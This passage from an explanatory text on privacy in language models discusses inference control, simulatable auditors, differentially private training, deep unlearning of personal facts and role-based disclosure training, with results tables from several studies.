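3. Ben's score can't be 99 or more, so his and Ann's are between 0 and 1. Carl's is between 49 and 50.

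The user now knows all three scores to within a point. Kenthapadi's doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, reports that an attacker could use some previously proposed auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

The remedy is a simulatable auditor, which uses only the queries and its earlier answers to decide whether to answer a new query. The user has the same information and could predict the decision, so a refusal reveals nothing new. In the clinic example, a total of 15 could mean three patients with 5 visits each, so the auditor would refuse to give the highest number even if the true answer was 7.

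This makes the auditor refuse many harmless queries. With test scores, it would have to refuse every query for the sum of two scores, because the sum could always be 0, which would reveal that both scores are 0. The thesis also describes a probabilistic version that can allow a small risk of disclosure.

An assistant can follow the same principle by basing its refusals on the question and the person asking. It might decline every health question from a travel coordinator, whatever its notes contain. A healthy user may dislike this if they would happily say they are well. But if healthy users let their assistants answer, the remaining refusals will again suggest illness.

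Keeping track of what each user has already learned is also difficult, partly because anyone can open a second account with a chatbot. *Inference Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, warns that the computation often grows exponentially and that users may work together or register under two names.

A system that never refuses and never uses restricted data in its answers can still disclose those data. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, a later paper on databases, points out that the permitted data may depend on the restricted data, much as a request for a refrigerator depends on an illness. It criticizes protections that only prevent a hidden value from being reconstructed exactly, and adopts a stricter standard called full deniability, which requires that answers reveal nothing about the sensitive data.

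### What private training limits

Refusals leave a model's knowledge in place, while differentially private training limits what the model learns from each record. In each step of a common procedure, the training program takes a batch of records and calculates how each one would change the weights. It scales down any change above a set size, adds up the changes, adds random noise, and updates the weights with the result. The scaling keeps an unusual record from having a large effect, and the noise hides much of the effect that remains.

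Differentially private training works well against recall of arbitrary details. Suppose Maria Lindqvist's eight-digit phone number appears in one document, and a model trained without that document would produce the number with a probability of one in 100 million. With ε = 1, training on the document can raise this probability to at most 2.72 in 100 million. Even with ε = 8, which is usually considered weak protection, the limit is about 3 in 100,000. Practical procedures usually add a small fixed allowance to these limits.

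The guarantee weakens if the number appears in many documents, as many of the Enron addresses that GPT-Neo recalled did. If ε = 1 applies to each document, 30 documents can together change a probability by a factor of exp(30), or about 10 trillion, which is no protection. A developer can apply the limit to all of one person's documents together, but those documents are hard to identify on the open web.

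Private training does little to prevent guesses based on names. A model associates "Lindqvist" with Swedish because the association appears in many people's documents, so leaving out Maria's would hardly change it. The same is true of a company's address format. Private training also did not reliably reduce attribute inference in Jayaraman and Evans's experiments.

The guarantee also doesn't cover text in the context, such as Anna's notes or the commuter's comment. Knowledge about Melbourne's roads comes from many writers, so a model could still learn it under private training. But private training might weaken inferences from very obscure cues. If only one person online had mentioned a village custom, the model would probably not learn which village it belongs to.

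### Forgetting a fact and the facts that imply it

A model can sometimes unlearn a personal fact. Developers usually test this by asking for the fact directly, but the model may still hold other facts from which anyone could work it out.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an invented family. A developer removes from a model the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. The model still holds the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and that he is Camila's husband. Someone who extracts both can conclude that Wyatt is Camila's child.

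The paper defines deep unlearning with a set of facts K that the model holds and a set of rules R. One rule is

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains the facts in K and everything that follows from them by the rules. If unlearning removes the set U, it has deeply unlearned the target fact k when

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

In other words, the target must not follow from the facts that remain. Suppose the model also holds the fact that Wyatt's mother is Camila:

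| Fact | Role |
|---|---|
| Camila's child is Wyatt | Target |
| Wyatt's mother is Camila | Implies the target by itself |
| Wyatt's father is Xavier | Implies the target together with the marriage |
| Camila's husband is Xavier | Implies the target together with the father |

The developer has to remove the target, the fact about the mother, and either the fact about the father or the one about the marriage. Either set is minimal, meaning that the target would still follow if the model kept any fact in the set.

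Statistical agencies have the same problem with tables. *Inference Control* gives the example of a university that wants to publish average marks for combinations of subjects. Only two students took geology with chemistry, so each could work out the other's mark from the average. If the university withholds only that average, readers may be able to calculate it from other published averages, so the university ends up withholding four averages to protect one.

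To measure how well unlearning works, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces. They fine-tuned four models on these facts, then had each unlearn 55 family facts, one at a time. They measured what share of a minimal set each method removed, using the minimal set that gave the highest share, and what share of all other facts the model kept.

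They tested four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by making the target fact less probable. Negative preference optimization does the same but limits how far the model can drift from the original. The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the target fact until it overfits, then changes the original model's weights in the opposite direction. Who's Harry Potter also uses an overfitted copy but adjusts next-word probabilities instead of weights.

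The table shows how many of the other facts survived when a method had removed at least 80% of a minimal set.

| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 66% | 62% | 77% | 72% |
| Negative preference optimization | 53% | 41% | 69% | 74% |
| Task vector | 56% | 56% | 64% | 63% |
| Who's Harry Potter | 13% | 21% | 7% | 19% |

Even in the best result, unlearning a single fact removed 23% of the model's other facts. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage, but deep unlearning sometimes requires removing more than ten facts. The damage was greatest among facts closely related to the target. With gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. A person who asked a company to remove one fact about their family might therefore cause the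 model to lose much of its information about their relatives.

The 80% threshold is lenient, because the target can still be deduced unless a method removes every fact in at least one minimal set. In the example, a method that removed the target and the fact about the mother would score two thirds, but anyone could still deduce the target from the facts about the father and the marriage.

The rules don't always hold for real families. Xavier might have had Wyatt with someone else before he married Camila, and the rule would then wrongly name Camila as the mother. An outsider who learned that Xavier is Wyatt's father and is married to Camila would think it likely, though not certain, that she is the mother. This can still be a disclosure under Dalenius's definition, but the formal test counts only what follows from a listed rule.

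### Cutting the supporting facts

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, published a method in September that looks for the supporting facts inside the model and removes as few as possible. They call it DUMIC:

1. The system asks the model about the person in the target fact, then about the people named in the answers, and so on. It also decodes the model's internal activity to find relevant names that the answers left out.
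2. Another model checks whether each chain of facts really supports the target. The system then keeps only facts that the original model knows with enough confidence.
3. The system chooses a set of facts that breaks every chain at the lowest total cost, where a fact costs more if the model is more confident of it. An ordinary unlearning method then removes these facts and the target.

The paper uses the Harry Potter novels. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. With invented confidences, the model might support this through either parent:

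| Chain | Facts and confidence | Cheapest fact to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Through Arthur | Father of Ron (0.9), father of Ginny (0.6) | Father of Ginny |
| Through Molly | Mother of Ron (0.8), mother of Ginny (0.7) | Mother of Ginny |

Removing the two cheapest facts costs 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 and breaks both chains. Removing all four would cost 3.0.

The researchers tested this on 100 well-supported facts from the novels, using two models with about 30 billion weights each. The unlearning score measures how much the supporting chains have weakened, where 0 means no change and 1 means every chain is broken. The other score is the share of questions about nearby facts that the model answers as it did before. These are the results for gradient ascent.

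| Facts removed | Qwen3.5: chains | Qwen3.5: nearby facts | Gemma 4: chains | Gemma 4: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.96 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and the facts chosen by DUMIC | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Removing all the supporting facts badly damaged Gemma 4, and its score on a test of general reasoning fell to zero. DUMIC avoided this, but the score still fell from 0.81 to 0.70. Across the five unlearning methods tested, DUMIC changed 5% to 26% of the answers about nearby facts but barely reduced general knowledge.

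An average score of 0.93 may still leave a target exposed, because one intact chain is enough to infer the target. The reference data for Qwen3.5 contained about 32 chains per target. If the 0.07 shortfall came entirely from intact chains, about two would remain for each target.

DUMIC can break only the chains it finds. Its search found valid chains for 96% of the targets on Qwen3.5 and 93% on Gemma 4, but missed many individual chains. DUMIC also became less effective with more targets, and on Qwen3.5 the average score across the five methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. The researchers suggest the search may have covered the additional targets less well. A company with thousands of deletion requests would have a much harder task.

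The facts concern famous fictional characters, whose relationships appear in many documents. Facts about a private person probably have fewer supporting chains in a model, but it may also be harder for the search to extract facts that the model has learned only weakly.

Deep unlearning protects against inferences that combine several facts recalled from the weights, but it doesn't help if one of those facts is in the context. After unlearning Camila's marriage, a model can still infer who her child is if its weights still store who Wyatt's father is and a user pastes in the wedding announcement. Guesses and inferences based on general knowledge are harder still to remove. To stop a model from inferring the commuter's city, a developer would have to remove information about where drivers use hook turns, which would make the model worse at answering questions about Melbourne.

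### Matching an answer to the reader's role

When a model needs private facts to do its job, a developer can leave its knowledge intact and train it to reveal different amounts to different readers. Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) call this graduated disclosure in *Contextual Candour*. When asked about a company's quarter, their model might tell an analyst about revenue trends, and an executive about both revenue trends and merger plans.

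The researchers used invented company records, with four roles from intern to executive, and clinical records, with three roles from administrator to medical staff. The model always receives the complete record, and the system supplies the reader's role. During training, other models judge its answers. The model receives a reward when an answer's level of detail suits the role, and a penalty when the answer reveals a fact the reader is not allowed to see, even in paraphrased or rounded form.

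The table shows how often an answer revealed at least one unauthorized fact, and how often this happened when the same models were only given the policy as an instruction.

| Model | Company records, instruction | Company records, training | Clinical records, instruction | Clinical records, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 47% | 6% | 58% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 15% | 45% | 38% |
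| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 17% | 53% | 27% |

On the company records, 94% to 96% of the trained models' answers were still correct, so they didn't achieve this by refusing everything. But the average leak rates understate the risk for restricted readers, because they include readers who are allowed to see everything, for whom leaks hardly ever occur.

These tests don't measure inference. The judge checks each answer for exact, paraphrased or approximate versions of the facts on a forbidden list. The researchers also designed the records so that a reader couldn't infer the more sensitive facts from the less sensitive ones. Real records are rarely like this. For example, administrators might be allowed to see a patient's appointments but not the diagnosis. An answer that mentions three dialysis sessions a week would contain only permitted facts, but almost any reader would conclude that the patient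 has kidney failure.

A test for inference could use a simulated recipient and control runs, as InferPriv does. The control runs would also show whether the trained model's wording changes when it has a fact to withhold. Srivastav and colleagues set the target level of detail by role, much as a simulatable auditor decides whether to answer a query without using the data. But the forbidden facts are still in their model's input, so its wording may depend on them.

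### Methods and routes

The table compares these changes to the model with filters against copied text and with changes to what the model reads or sends.

| Method | Recall from the weights | Guess from a name | Inference from the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter against copied text | Blocks long exact copies but misses paraphrases and many short facts | No effect | No effect |
| Refusal | Blocks requests the model recognizes | Blocks requests the model recognizes | Blocks open requests, but users can ask about the cue alone |
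| Differentially private training | Limits what one record contributes, less so if a fact is repeated | Leaves patterns shared by many people | Does not cover text supplied after training |
| Unlearning the fact alone | Stops direct recall, but other facts may imply it | Little effect | Little effect |
| Deep unlearning | Also weakens supporting facts, at the cost of other knowledge | Little effect unless the model loses general knowledge | Little effect unless the model loses general knowledge |
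| Training by reader's role | Not tested | Not tested | Reduces stated and paraphrased facts, but not tested against inference |
| Withholding notes or rewriting text | Leaves the weights unchanged | Helps only if it removes the name | Removes the evidence if someone finds all the cues |
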